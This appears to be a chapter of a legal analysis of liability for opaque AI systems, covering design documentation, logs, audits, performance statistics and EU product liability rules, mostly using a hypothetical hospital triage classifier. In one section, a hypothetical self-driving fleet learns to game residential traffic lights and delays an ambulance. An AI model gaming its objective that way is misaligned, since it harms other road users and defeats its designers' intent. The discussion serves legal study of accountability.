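In their earlier Berkeley white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to list the features and objectives they considered and rejected. This may be the most useful part for a claimant. A claimant who needs to show a reasonable alternative design normally has to pay an expert to invent one. If the developer's report notes that it considered predicting heart attacks within 30 days but dropped the idea because collecting the labels would take two months, the claimant can get both an alternative and the time it required from the developer's own files.

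Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with every version would not serve the same purpose. A deployed system's effects change over time, and separate descriptions can miss how one update interacts with the next. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected of it, and what evidence would show that they were wrong. Users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same when the model changes, so the nurse's screen would look identical after the vendor replaced the classifier.

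One Reward Report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve with user feedback. Working through the template with Meta's designers raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the language model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. This shows that people can write a Reward Report for a real product, but it isn't evidence that writing one improves designers' decisions.

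Kroll's later paper *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses "traceability" for the goal of these documents, which is to connect what a system did with records of how and why people built it and how they made their decisions. Traceability in this sense is a property of the development process, so a vendor can have it even if no expert can trace the 0.31 to a training record. The ability to replay every step of training does not guarantee it.

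Someone must still judge even a perfect set of records. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software development by AI agents, quotes a technical definition under which each element of a product should establish "its reason for existing". The paper points out that the record does not show whether the reason was a good one.

### A fleet that games the traffic lights

In the Berkeley white paper, Gilbert and colleagues make the bolder claim that Reward Reports will make harms more foreseeable and so allow courts to find a design decision negligent. They imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that has learned to game the traffic signals of a residential neighbourhood, forcing other road users to work around it. They ask who is at fault: the designers who failed to document this behaviour, the city planners who allowed the fleet despite documented risks, or the fleet's managers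 who hid the documentation.

This example, with invented dates, shows how successive reports could help. In their first report, in January, the designers state that they rewarded short journeys and rejected a penalty for delaying other traffic because it made the fleet slower. In April, an engineer studying the driving logs finds that the cars approach junctions in groups, which keeps the lights green for them, and records this in the changelog. In June, an ambulance gets stuck in the resulting queue of other traffic and its patient suffers.

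In January nobody knew about the trick with the lights, but the designers had considered delays to other traffic and accepted them, so a court could find that this type of harm was foreseeable. The company knew about the trick from April. If its managers removed the entry from the copy they sent to the city in May, they misled the city. If the city received the entry and did nothing, it shares the blame. A court could establish all this without examining the model's parameters.

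However, designers can't write down what they haven't noticed. An honest report on the triage classifier might never have mentioned that it marked down patients with round blood pressure readings, and the harm would then be no more foreseeable than before. (*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability because the path to a harm was novel or obscure.)

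The claim also gives designers a reason to write less. The engineer who recorded the April finding made it much easier to hold the company liable in June. If she had kept quiet, the company could have claimed that it didn't foresee the harm. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence removes a small part of this problem by barring claimants from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. If the vendor adds a test for jaw pain after the man's heart attack, he can't offer the new test as proof that the earlier testing was careless. But the rule doesn't cover warnings written before the harm. Engineers will keep writing such warnings only if a missing record costs the company at least as much as a damaging one.

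### What operating logs can establish

The April finding came from the cars' driving logs. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records a system produces as it runs, such as logs of what happened, from records about the system, such as test reports and training manuals, which often describe what should happen.

The federal investigation of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows what logs can prove. The test car's logs recorded that its sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path across the road. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms.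 The logs didn't show why the software took a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle, but they led investigators to two choices people had made, to discard the positions and to delay the braking.

For the triage classifier, a useful log would record the model version, everything the nurse typed, the score, the cut-off, the time, and what she did next. It could prove that the hospital was still using a version the vendor had withdrawn, or that nurses discharged patients before the score appeared. It would not include anything the nurse saw but had no field to enter, such as the man's sweating.

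People can also tamper with a log. One person surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues described coworkers who altered records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A simple protection is to store a digital fingerprint with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, so an outsider who holds a copy of the latest one will notice. This does not catch entries that were false from the start.

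### Bathaee's sliding scale

Once the records have shown what people did, the court needs to know how much care to expect of them. Bathaee would vary the test with two things, how closely people supervised the system and how transparent it was:

| | Transparent model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The ordinary tests of intent and causation apply | Was it justified to rely on a system with so little insight into how it worked? |
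| Less supervision | Did its creator or user take reasonable care in designing, testing, limiting and monitoring it? | Was it reasonable to use it at all? |

He takes the lower row from the law of agency, under which an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising an employee, even if the employer never ordered the harmful act. He goes further for autonomous systems in the most dangerous settings, such as medical procedures, where he would hold the user or creator to what he accepts is equivalent to strict liability.

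The scale also changes the intent tests. If a bank relied on an autonomous black box to appraise houses, the burden of proof would shift from the investor to the bank, which would have to show that the appraisals were justified. In a case like that of the prisoner with the biased sentence, evidence that the government negligently trained or tested an autonomous model would be enough for the claim to proceed, although *Washington v. Davis* requires discriminatory intent.

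The triage classifier nominally belongs in the upper row, because a nurse makes the decision. If the log shows that nurses almost always followed the score, it belongs in the lower row, and the hospital has to defend using it at all. The row must depend on how people behaved, since otherwise a vendor could reduce its liability by adding an employee who clicks "approve". The other axis is harder to apply, because the classifier is a weak black box, which is only partly opaque, and Bathaee doesn't explain how a court should measure degrees of opacity.

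Bathaee opposes laws that would set a minimum level of transparency for models. He thinks some useful systems could never meet it, regulators would end up choosing between designs, and only large firms could afford to comply. Record-keeping rules avoid the first two problems, because any developer can record what it did, whatever it built. They don't avoid the third, because documenting a triage classifier might take as many hours at a company with five employees as at one with 5,000.

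### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could avoid liability that depends on intention by using programs that have none. They would use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Where a legal rule still requires intention, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Gervais and Nay would instead have courts weigh several factors before treating a system's conduct as intentional.

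Some legal rules depend on what a person actually thought. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because a rule stricter on speakers would deter people from saying things that are true. Ayres and Balkin reply that fear of liability cannot deter a program. But it can affect the company that runs the program, which might block all questions about politicians, including those the program would have answered correctly.

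One proposal would require the designers of a language model to take reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering harmful output, testing, and updating the system when new problems appear. They would also have to warn users, although a warning would not excuse a careless design. Carrying out each of these duties leaves records that a court can examine.

They cite the case of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, after their article appeared, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Without that evidence, an objective standard was of little use to him.

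Ayres and Balkin add the principle that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. In the triage case, this could mean that the hospital owes the man what a careful doctor would have given him. The classifier's mistake would then count as the hospital's own, and he could claim compensation even if everyone had bought, tested and used the classifier carefully. But when they discuss defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. If a court treated the classifier that way, careful parties would owe him nothing. The article supports both readings, which give opposite results when nobody was careless.

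### What the law requires and what compliance is worth

The EU's AI Act will make much of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers will have to describe the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is meant to optimise, and the trade-offs they made. This is close to the core of a Reward Report. Providers will have to keep this documentation for ten years, and the system will have to record events automatically while it runs. Like the other main duties for high-risk systems, these will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

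The Act lets providers and deployers delete automatic logs after six months in many cases, unless another law requires them to be kept longer. If the man's lawyer first wrote to the hospital after eight months, the log could already have been lawfully deleted. The documentation is meant for regulators, so a patient has no general right to read it.

Complying with a record-keeping law rarely protects a company from a lawsuit. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident. Obeying the statute is only evidence of care, and a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more. In Europe, the AI Act contains no rules on compensation, but courts applying the new product liability directive must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective.

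In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against the makers of medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Most AI devices have reached the market by a shorter route, which gives their makers much less protection from such claims.

Some legislators have proposed giving companies legal protection in return for compliance. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's duties on documentation and risk management. The presumption applied only when the state's attorney general enforced the Act, so it would not have applied to a patient's claim. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have gone further by giving developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their systems. Patients would then have depended on how carefully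 that body worked, and companies could have chosen which body to use. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. It also states that it does not limit an applicant's right to sue.

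*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18, or 4.6 percent, had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posted nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law.

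The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line did not reach the agency. Applicants would rarely have known they had anything to complain about, because the notice that should have told them was missing.

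The low penalties also gave employers with bad results a reason not to publish them. The fine is at most 500 dollars for a first violation and 1,500 for each later one, whereas a published ratio of 0.5 could help an applicant win a discrimination case. Too few audits became public to show much about whether audits improve hiring, but Local Law 144 is good evidence that a duty to publish records achieves little if the company decides whether the duty applies and nobody checks.

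### Do records only reward paperwork?

Critics of this approach fear that organisations will get better at producing documents without becoming more careful, and that courts will mistake the documents for care. This has already happened in employment law. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American judges came to treat an employer's anti-discrimination policies as evidence that it had not discriminated, often without asking whether the policies worked.

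Chappidi and colleagues give a simpler example of people adapting to a record. When employers began to count office attendance by badge swipes, some employees swiped in, had a coffee and left. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours. Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to evade or resist record-keeping. However, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. The respondents came from an online panel, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the survey is better evidence that evasion occurs than of how common it is. The most common reason for keeping records, which 74 percent gave, was to monitor or improve the system's performance, and records kept for that purpose may omit what an injured person needs.

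The best reply to the critics is to give most weight to records that an outsider can check. Kroll notes that software engineers often regard tests as the most reliable documentation of a program, because a test specifies what the program should do and anyone with access can run it again. A sentence in the triage vendor's report about testing on a diverse range of patients should therefore carry almost no weight, but a saved file of 400 heart patients without chest pain should carry a lot if it includes their scores and the version of the classifier that produced them. The man's expert can then run the same patients through that version. If the expert counts 60 missed heart attacks where the vendor reported 12, the man can use the vendor's own records as evidence against it.

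## Can measured performance replace tracing?

If the man's expert finds that the classifier missed 60 of the vendor's 400 heart patients without chest pain, she knows it fails on 15 percent of them, though she can't say why. Some philosophers and lawyers think that figure matters more than a reason would. They would let people rely on a model that has been right often enough, and would judge a harmful one by its results, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

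### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, Alex John London argued for judging medical AI by its accuracy, as doctors already judge some drugs by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works is still uncertain. Plausible theories, however, have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred the most drastic operation for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved this. London concludes that where people poorly understand the causes of an illness, a careful test of whether something works deserves more trust than an account of why it should. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument because hospitals would hold models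 to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

London also interprets the pneumonia model differently. He points out that its low risk rating for asthmatics was correct for patients under standard care, and that the danger came from using the rating to decide who needed that care. He would therefore have regulators restrict each system to the task it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The triage classifier fails this standard because the developer tested it only on predicting past admissions.

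In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. He calls this philosophical theory computational reliabilism. An earlier version, *Grounds for trust* (2019), dealt with computer simulations. A good track record is evidence of reliability but isn't the same thing, since an unreliable algorithm can have a lucky run.

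Durán does not think a test score is enough to establish reliability. He also asks whether the algorithm fits accepted scientific knowledge, whether people with the right expertise helped build it, and whether others have tested and debated its results. His main example is a network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. Given one photograph of a criminal and one of a non-criminal, it gave the criminal's the higher score about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. But criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which a face does not show. Critics Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that the network had mostly learned to detect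 smiles.

Durán's theory therefore supports replacing records with measurements less than its name suggests. He says the software in Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients radiation overdoses, was unreliable because its makers had tested it poorly, its error messages were cryptic and it had no backup safety mechanism. A court could establish all of this without tracing any dose, but it would need the maker's files. Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing these indicators when they conflict. If a classifier had excellent error rates but no heart specialist had helped to design it, a judge could not tell from the theory what to conclude.

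### What patients need to know

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that testing alone may sometimes justify a doctor in relying on a black box, but not when doctor and patient have to decide together. In an example he borrows from two other philosophers, a system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above a milder one. The right treatment also depends on her values, which accuracy figures don't measure.

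Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, strongly prefer models that people can read, but they answer part of this objection well. They say that patients making their own decisions need to know the risks, the benefits and the confidence attached to each, rather than the features behind a prediction. If the nurse had told the man that 1 in 100 patients with his score had a heart attack within a month, he might have asked to stay, even though she couldn't explain the score. Afnan and colleagues worry more that doctors will stop challenging a system they can't question, partly for fear of being sued if they overrule it.

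Apart from Holm's objection, the comparison with medicines is weak because a drug trial counts how many patients recover, while most tests of a model only count how often its output matches a label. A correct output helps patients only if somebody acts on it, and staff may ignore a warning they don't understand. The classifier may also be a different model next year, whereas aspirin will still contain the same molecule.

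Work on embryo selection shows that a high test score does not establish a benefit to patients. In fertility treatment, an embryologist usually has to choose one of several healthy-looking embryos to transfer. Afnan and colleagues discuss a system called IVY, which scored 0.93 on a common measure, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. But most of the embryos in the training and test data were so poor that a clinic would have discarded them anyway.

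A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80 percent of the failures are obviously poor embryos, which the model always ranks below the successes, and that among the healthy-looking ones it guesses at random. Its score is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

which most readers would take for an outstanding result, although the model is useless for the only choice the clinic has to make.

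When Afnan and colleagues wrote, nobody had published a randomised trial of such a system. Illingworth and colleagues published one in 2024, *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, which tested a similar deep-learning system with 1,066 patients. The pregnancy rate was 46.5 percent when the system chose the embryo and 48.2 percent when embryologists did. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial failed to show, as it aimed to, that the system was at most 5 percentage points worse. The system chose embryos about ten times faster than the embryologists did.

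### Three thousand tests without a failure

Even a test of exactly the right task has limits. Suppose the vendor runs the classifier on 3,000 patients and it makes no dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing every test is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

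As a rule of thumb, if a system passes $n$ tests without a failure, the vendor can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no more than about $3/n$. After 3,000 such tests the limit is about 0.1 percent, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, the vendor would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

The limit for any one group of patients is much weaker. If only 30 of the 3,000 were heart patients without chest pain, a perfect result on those 30 is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5 percent in that group. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the vendor took 100 records and varied each of them 30 times, it has learned much less than it would have from 3,000 independent tests.

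The result also applies only to patients like those tested. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It scored 0.63 on the same ranking measure as the embryo system, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. This system was not a deep network, and hospitals could have read its formula without learning how badly it would do on their own patients.

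Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. He takes this as a sign that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. The Watson example is weaker evidence than the sepsis study, because disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

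A discharge can become riskier even if the classifier recognises each kind of patient as well as before. Suppose it misses 10 percent of heart attacks and correctly clears 80 percent of other patients to go home. If 2 percent of 10,000 arrivals are having a heart attack, the hospital sends home 20 of them along with 7,840 other patients, so the risk for someone sent home is about 0.25 percent. If a nearby clinic then closes and the share of heart attacks rises to 6 percent, the hospital sends home 60 heart attack patients and 7,520 others, and the risk roughly triples to 0.8 percent. A hospital that still quoted the old figure would be misleading its patients. Hospitals therefore have to keep measuring the risk, which requires finding out what happened to the people they sent home.

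### A doctor, a fleet or a better model

A failure rate alone doesn't show whether somebody should pay. A court needs something to compare it with.

Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposed using a competent human as the standard of comparison. Once a supplier has shown that its system is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would stop treating the system as a product under strict liability and judge what it did by the negligence standard for people. In the triage case, the court would ask whether a competent doctor would have sent the man home. A competent doctor would not have, so the man could claim compensation without anyone explaining the score. Abbott would reduce companies' liability in this way to encourage them to automate when that saves lives. He argues that courts should eventually judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done.

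Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) proposes that courts look at the whole fleet instead. The same operating system drives every car of a given model, so each car's driving record is evidence about all of them, as if a single driver had covered millions of miles. If the manufacturer has tested the system adequately and the combined results show that it drives safely enough, the design is not defective, even though some cars will crash. The manufacturer must still warn buyers about the remaining risk and pay for crashes in which the system malfunctions.

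These two standards can lead to different rulings about the same patients. Suppose doctors would wrongly send home 20 of 10,000 patients and the classifier wrongly sends home 12. Doctors would also have missed 4 of those 12 but caught the other 8. The classifier has spared 16 patients from this error and exposed 8 others to it. If a court compares each decision with a doctor's, the 8 have a claim and the vendor gets no credit for the 16. If the court looks only at the total, nobody has a claim, because the classifier made fewer errors than doctors would have. Hospitals have good reason to buy such a classifier under either standard, and the dispute is over whether the 8 should bear the harm from an improvement that helped other people.

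American product law also allows a product to be compared with a safer version. Because of predictive multiplicity, a developer may be able to find an equally accurate model whose mistakes are less dangerous. Suppose the vendor's classifier and an alternative each make 500 errors on 10,000 patients. The vendor's misses 12 heart attacks and raises 488 false alarms, while the alternative misses 5 and raises 495. Nobody has to explain either network to see that the alternative was safer and gave the hospital almost no extra work.

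This comparison is open to abuse, though. An expert who trains a hundred versions will probably find one that would have kept the man in hospital, even if that version is no safer overall. A court should compare the models across all patients, using records the expert did not use to choose the alternative. It should also ask whether the developer could have found the alternative before the sale.

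All three comparisons adapt legal ideas much older than neural networks. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that law should usually deal with new technology this way, because general principles last while rules written for one technology go out of date and tend to favour established companies. Performance data fit that approach well, but general principles don't oblige anyone to collect the data a court needs to make any of these comparisons.

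### What Waymo's crash data show

The most extensive data for judging a fleet come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, published a comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and estimated the human crash rate from police records in the same areas. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones.

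Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85 percent lower, but there were so few that the margin of error ran from 39 to 99 percent. Waymo's later figures, for about 96 million miles up to June 2025, showed 91 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse and 80 percent fewer with any injury.

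One objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers it. The study compared insurance claims for which Waymo was liable over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving the newest cars, it still had 86 and 90 percent fewer. The result is more convincing because the study used a different kind of data, but Waymo staff were among its authors too.

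We can't yet tell from these figures how often the cars kill people. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 96 million miles are too few for a useful comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. This is the same rule of thumb as before, 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

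Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has long studied the safety of these cars, makes a different criticism. He argues that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving in a particular situation, or a shift of risk onto people who were safer before. Events in Austin soon illustrated this. The school district there reported at least 19 occasions in the autumn of 2025 on which Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, and Waymo recalled its software in December. No competent driver would do this repeatedly, but because the cars injured no children in those incidents, a court that looked only at the fleet's injury total would miss the problem and find Waymo's driving excellent.

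### The four-fifths rule

Discrimination law has its own performance measure. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. This uses the same impact ratio as New York's audits, but adds a threshold. If a tool advances 42 percent of women and 60 percent of men, the ratio is

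$$\frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.70$$

which is below 0.80, so the tool needs a closer look. The ratio does not show what caused the gap. The tool may penalise career breaks, the employer may have advertised in places that attracted well-qualified men and less-qualified women, or the vendor may have trained the tool on past hiring by biased managers. Under American employment law, a gap of this kind can shift the argument to whether the procedure is necessary for the job and whether a less discriminatory one would serve as well. An employer has to answer those questions even if nobody can read the model.

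The same ratio can arise by chance in a small sample. With 100 women and 100 men, an unbiased procedure would produce a gap as large as 42 versus 60 percent only about once in 90 times. With 50 of each, it would do so about once in 14 times, and many experts would not count that gap as proof of bias.

The rule also works badly for rare and serious errors. Suppose the triage classifier recognises 97 percent of women's heart attacks and 99 percent of men's. The ratio of these success rates is 0.98, far above four-fifths, so an auditor who reports only that ratio would pass the classifier. But it misses 3 percent of women's heart attacks and 1 percent of men's, so a woman having a heart attack is three times as likely as a man having one to be sent home.

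### An average of 151 audits

Hilbert uses a much broader figure to argue that AI fails at a measurable rate. The 151 independent audits Hilbert cites found that about 8 to 10 percent of algorithmic recommendations are potentially harmful, a rate Hilbert calls "directly comparable to food and drug defect rates" that lead to federal oversight.

His source, *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), supports a narrower claim. The 151 audits come from only 33 studies, so many share a method and a research team. All examine systems that recommend or rank content, and 86 concern YouTube, so they provide no evidence about models that diagnose patients or approve loans. A recommendation counted as "bad" if it was potentially harmful, whether or not it hurt anyone.

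The "8 to 10 percent" average is also sensitive to a few audits that found very high rates. These raised the mean to 10.1 percent, while the median was 5.9. The highest rate, 94.9 percent, came from a study that started from videos already unsuitable for children. In 50 of the audits, the researchers began with harmful material, for instance by searching for conspiracy theories, so the result doesn't measure what ordinary users see. Hilbert and colleagues say their sample probably overstates the risk. They found no significant difference between platforms and treat this as evidence that the rate is consistent. But results ranged from 0 to 94.9 percent, and the audits may have been too few and too varied to reveal a difference.

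The study compares recommendations with contaminated food, faulty consumer goods, football and smoking, but not with drugs. The food comparison is also awkward in an argument for stricter rules, because some of its figures are levels that American regulators accept, such as mould or insects in about 7 percent of samples.

The study is more persuasive when it argues that secrecy and complexity need not prevent measurement. Coca-Cola has kept its recipe secret for over a century, but health authorities have still studied the drink's effects. Hilbert and colleagues also found no correlation between how much useful material a system recommended and how much harmful material it recommended. One group of search results was about 25 percent bad and 3 percent good, while others were over 50 percent good and 2 percent bad. They infer that equally useful but safer designs probably exist. This is a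 reasonable lead for someone seeking an alternative design, but the comparison covers only 50 audits, which differed in topic as well as algorithm.

### One injury in three

Performance data describe groups, and a lawsuit usually concerns one person. Suppose that 2 percent of patients suffer serious harm when doctors decide who goes home, and 3 percent when the classifier does. Suppose also that the patients are otherwise alike, and that the classifier prevents none of the harm that would have happened anyway. Among 10,000 patients, 300 now suffer harm instead of 200. The classifier caused 100 of the 300 injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular one is

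$$\frac{3\% - 2\%}{3\%} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the court has no other evidence about individual patients, none of the 300 can show that the classifier more likely than not caused their injury, so all of them lose, although everyone agrees that it injured 100 people. They could meet that standard only if the harm rate had more than doubled, to above 4 percent. An American appeal court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, when it required families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

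The one-third figure assumes that the classifier prevents no injuries. If it prevented injury in 50 of the original 200 patients, then 150 of the 300 injuries are new, and the chance rises to one half. One-third is therefore a minimum, and the totals alone aren't enough to determine how much higher the true figure is.

The answer also depends on which patients the court counts. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 arrived with jaw or back pain but no chest pain, and harm in this group rose from 5 to 20 percent, or from 10 people to 40. The classifier then caused at least 30 of those 40 injuries, so each injured patient in the group has a 75 percent chance of having been harmed by it. Among the other 9,800 patients, injuries rose from 190 to 260, so the chance is only 27 percent. The man with jaw pain would lose on the hospital's overall figures and win on the figures for patients like him. His lawyer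 should ask for the narrower figures, but the vendor's expert can reply that the result reverses in an even narrower group, such as men in their fifties with a normal pulse, and eventually the groups become too small to measure.

Proportional liability avoids this all-or-nothing result. If each of the 300 injured patients lost 600,000 dollars, the company would pay each of them a third of that, or 200,000 dollars, for a total of 60 million. It would owe the same total if the court could identify the 100 patients harmed by the classifier. Under the ordinary test, the company would pay nothing and would have no financial reason to fix the classifier. The ordinary test can also make a company pay too much. If harm rose from 2 to 5 percent, each of the 500 injured patients could show a 60 percent chance that the classifier caused the injury, and the company would have to compensate all 500 even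 though the classifier caused only 300 of the injuries.

Courts already use statistics in place of tracing in a few areas. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer when the patient had a 37.5 percent chance of survival. The patient would probably have died anyway, but the state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5 percent of $875,000 for the lost chance. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug could not tell which company had made it, and the California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market.

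Proportional liability has considerable drawbacks. The 100 real victims receive a third of what they lost, and 200 people receive money for injuries that the classifier did not cause, so the rule fits badly with corrective justice. All 300 must bring claims, each for a smaller sum, and the cost of experts could use up much of it. A compensation fund might pay them at lower cost. Proportional liability also deals only with causation, so in a negligence claim the patients must still prove that somebody was careless.

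A formula based on totals also gives the wrong answer for a system that makes patients safer on average. In the earlier example, the classifier reduced the number of patients wrongly sent home from 20 to 12. There is no extra harm in total, so the formula awards nothing, even though a doctor would not have sent 8 of those 12 home. The hospital could look for those 8 by mixing the records of the 12 with those of other patients and giving them all to doctors who don't know the scores or what happened next. If nine out of ten doctors would have kept the man in hospital, he has evidence about his own case that the vendor can't rebut by citing the average.

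## Can the law assign liability without tracing the decision?

If nine out of ten doctors would have kept the man with jaw pain in hospital, he has good evidence that the classifier got his case wrong. He still has no evidence that anyone was careless, so a negligence claim could fail. In a product liability claim he does not have to prove carelessness, only a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. How much this helps him depends on what a court will accept as proof of a defect in a network that nobody can explain.

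In 2022, Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined this problem through three hypothetical cases involving a cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a robot used in teaching. In the first, the cleaning robot runs into a baby stroller parked in a shopping centre in front of a banner with similar colours. The family knows what happened, but the fault could lie in the robot's vision model, its training images or a dirty sensor. To find out which, they would need the producer's files and an expert to read them. The researchers concluded that the law should lighten the burden of proof on victims. At the time, Europe's product liability rules dated from 1985. Lawyers disagreed about whether the rules covered software, and the rules gave victims no right to see the producer's evidence.

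The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and fills both gaps by requiring each member state to change its own law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

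### Software as a product, and what makes it defective

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now expressly counts as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, this includes AI systems, whether a hospital installs them on its own computers or uses them over the internet. Information does not count as a product, so the rules don't cover an e-book with bad medical advice or bare source code. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

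A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it carries a warning. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular patient expected. It looks at the instructions, the foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, any recall, and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold.

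Under the directive, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective. This fits a triage classifier, which hospitals use partly to avoid sending seriously ill people home. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so the vendor can't avoid liability by arguing that the network's behaviour was unexpected.

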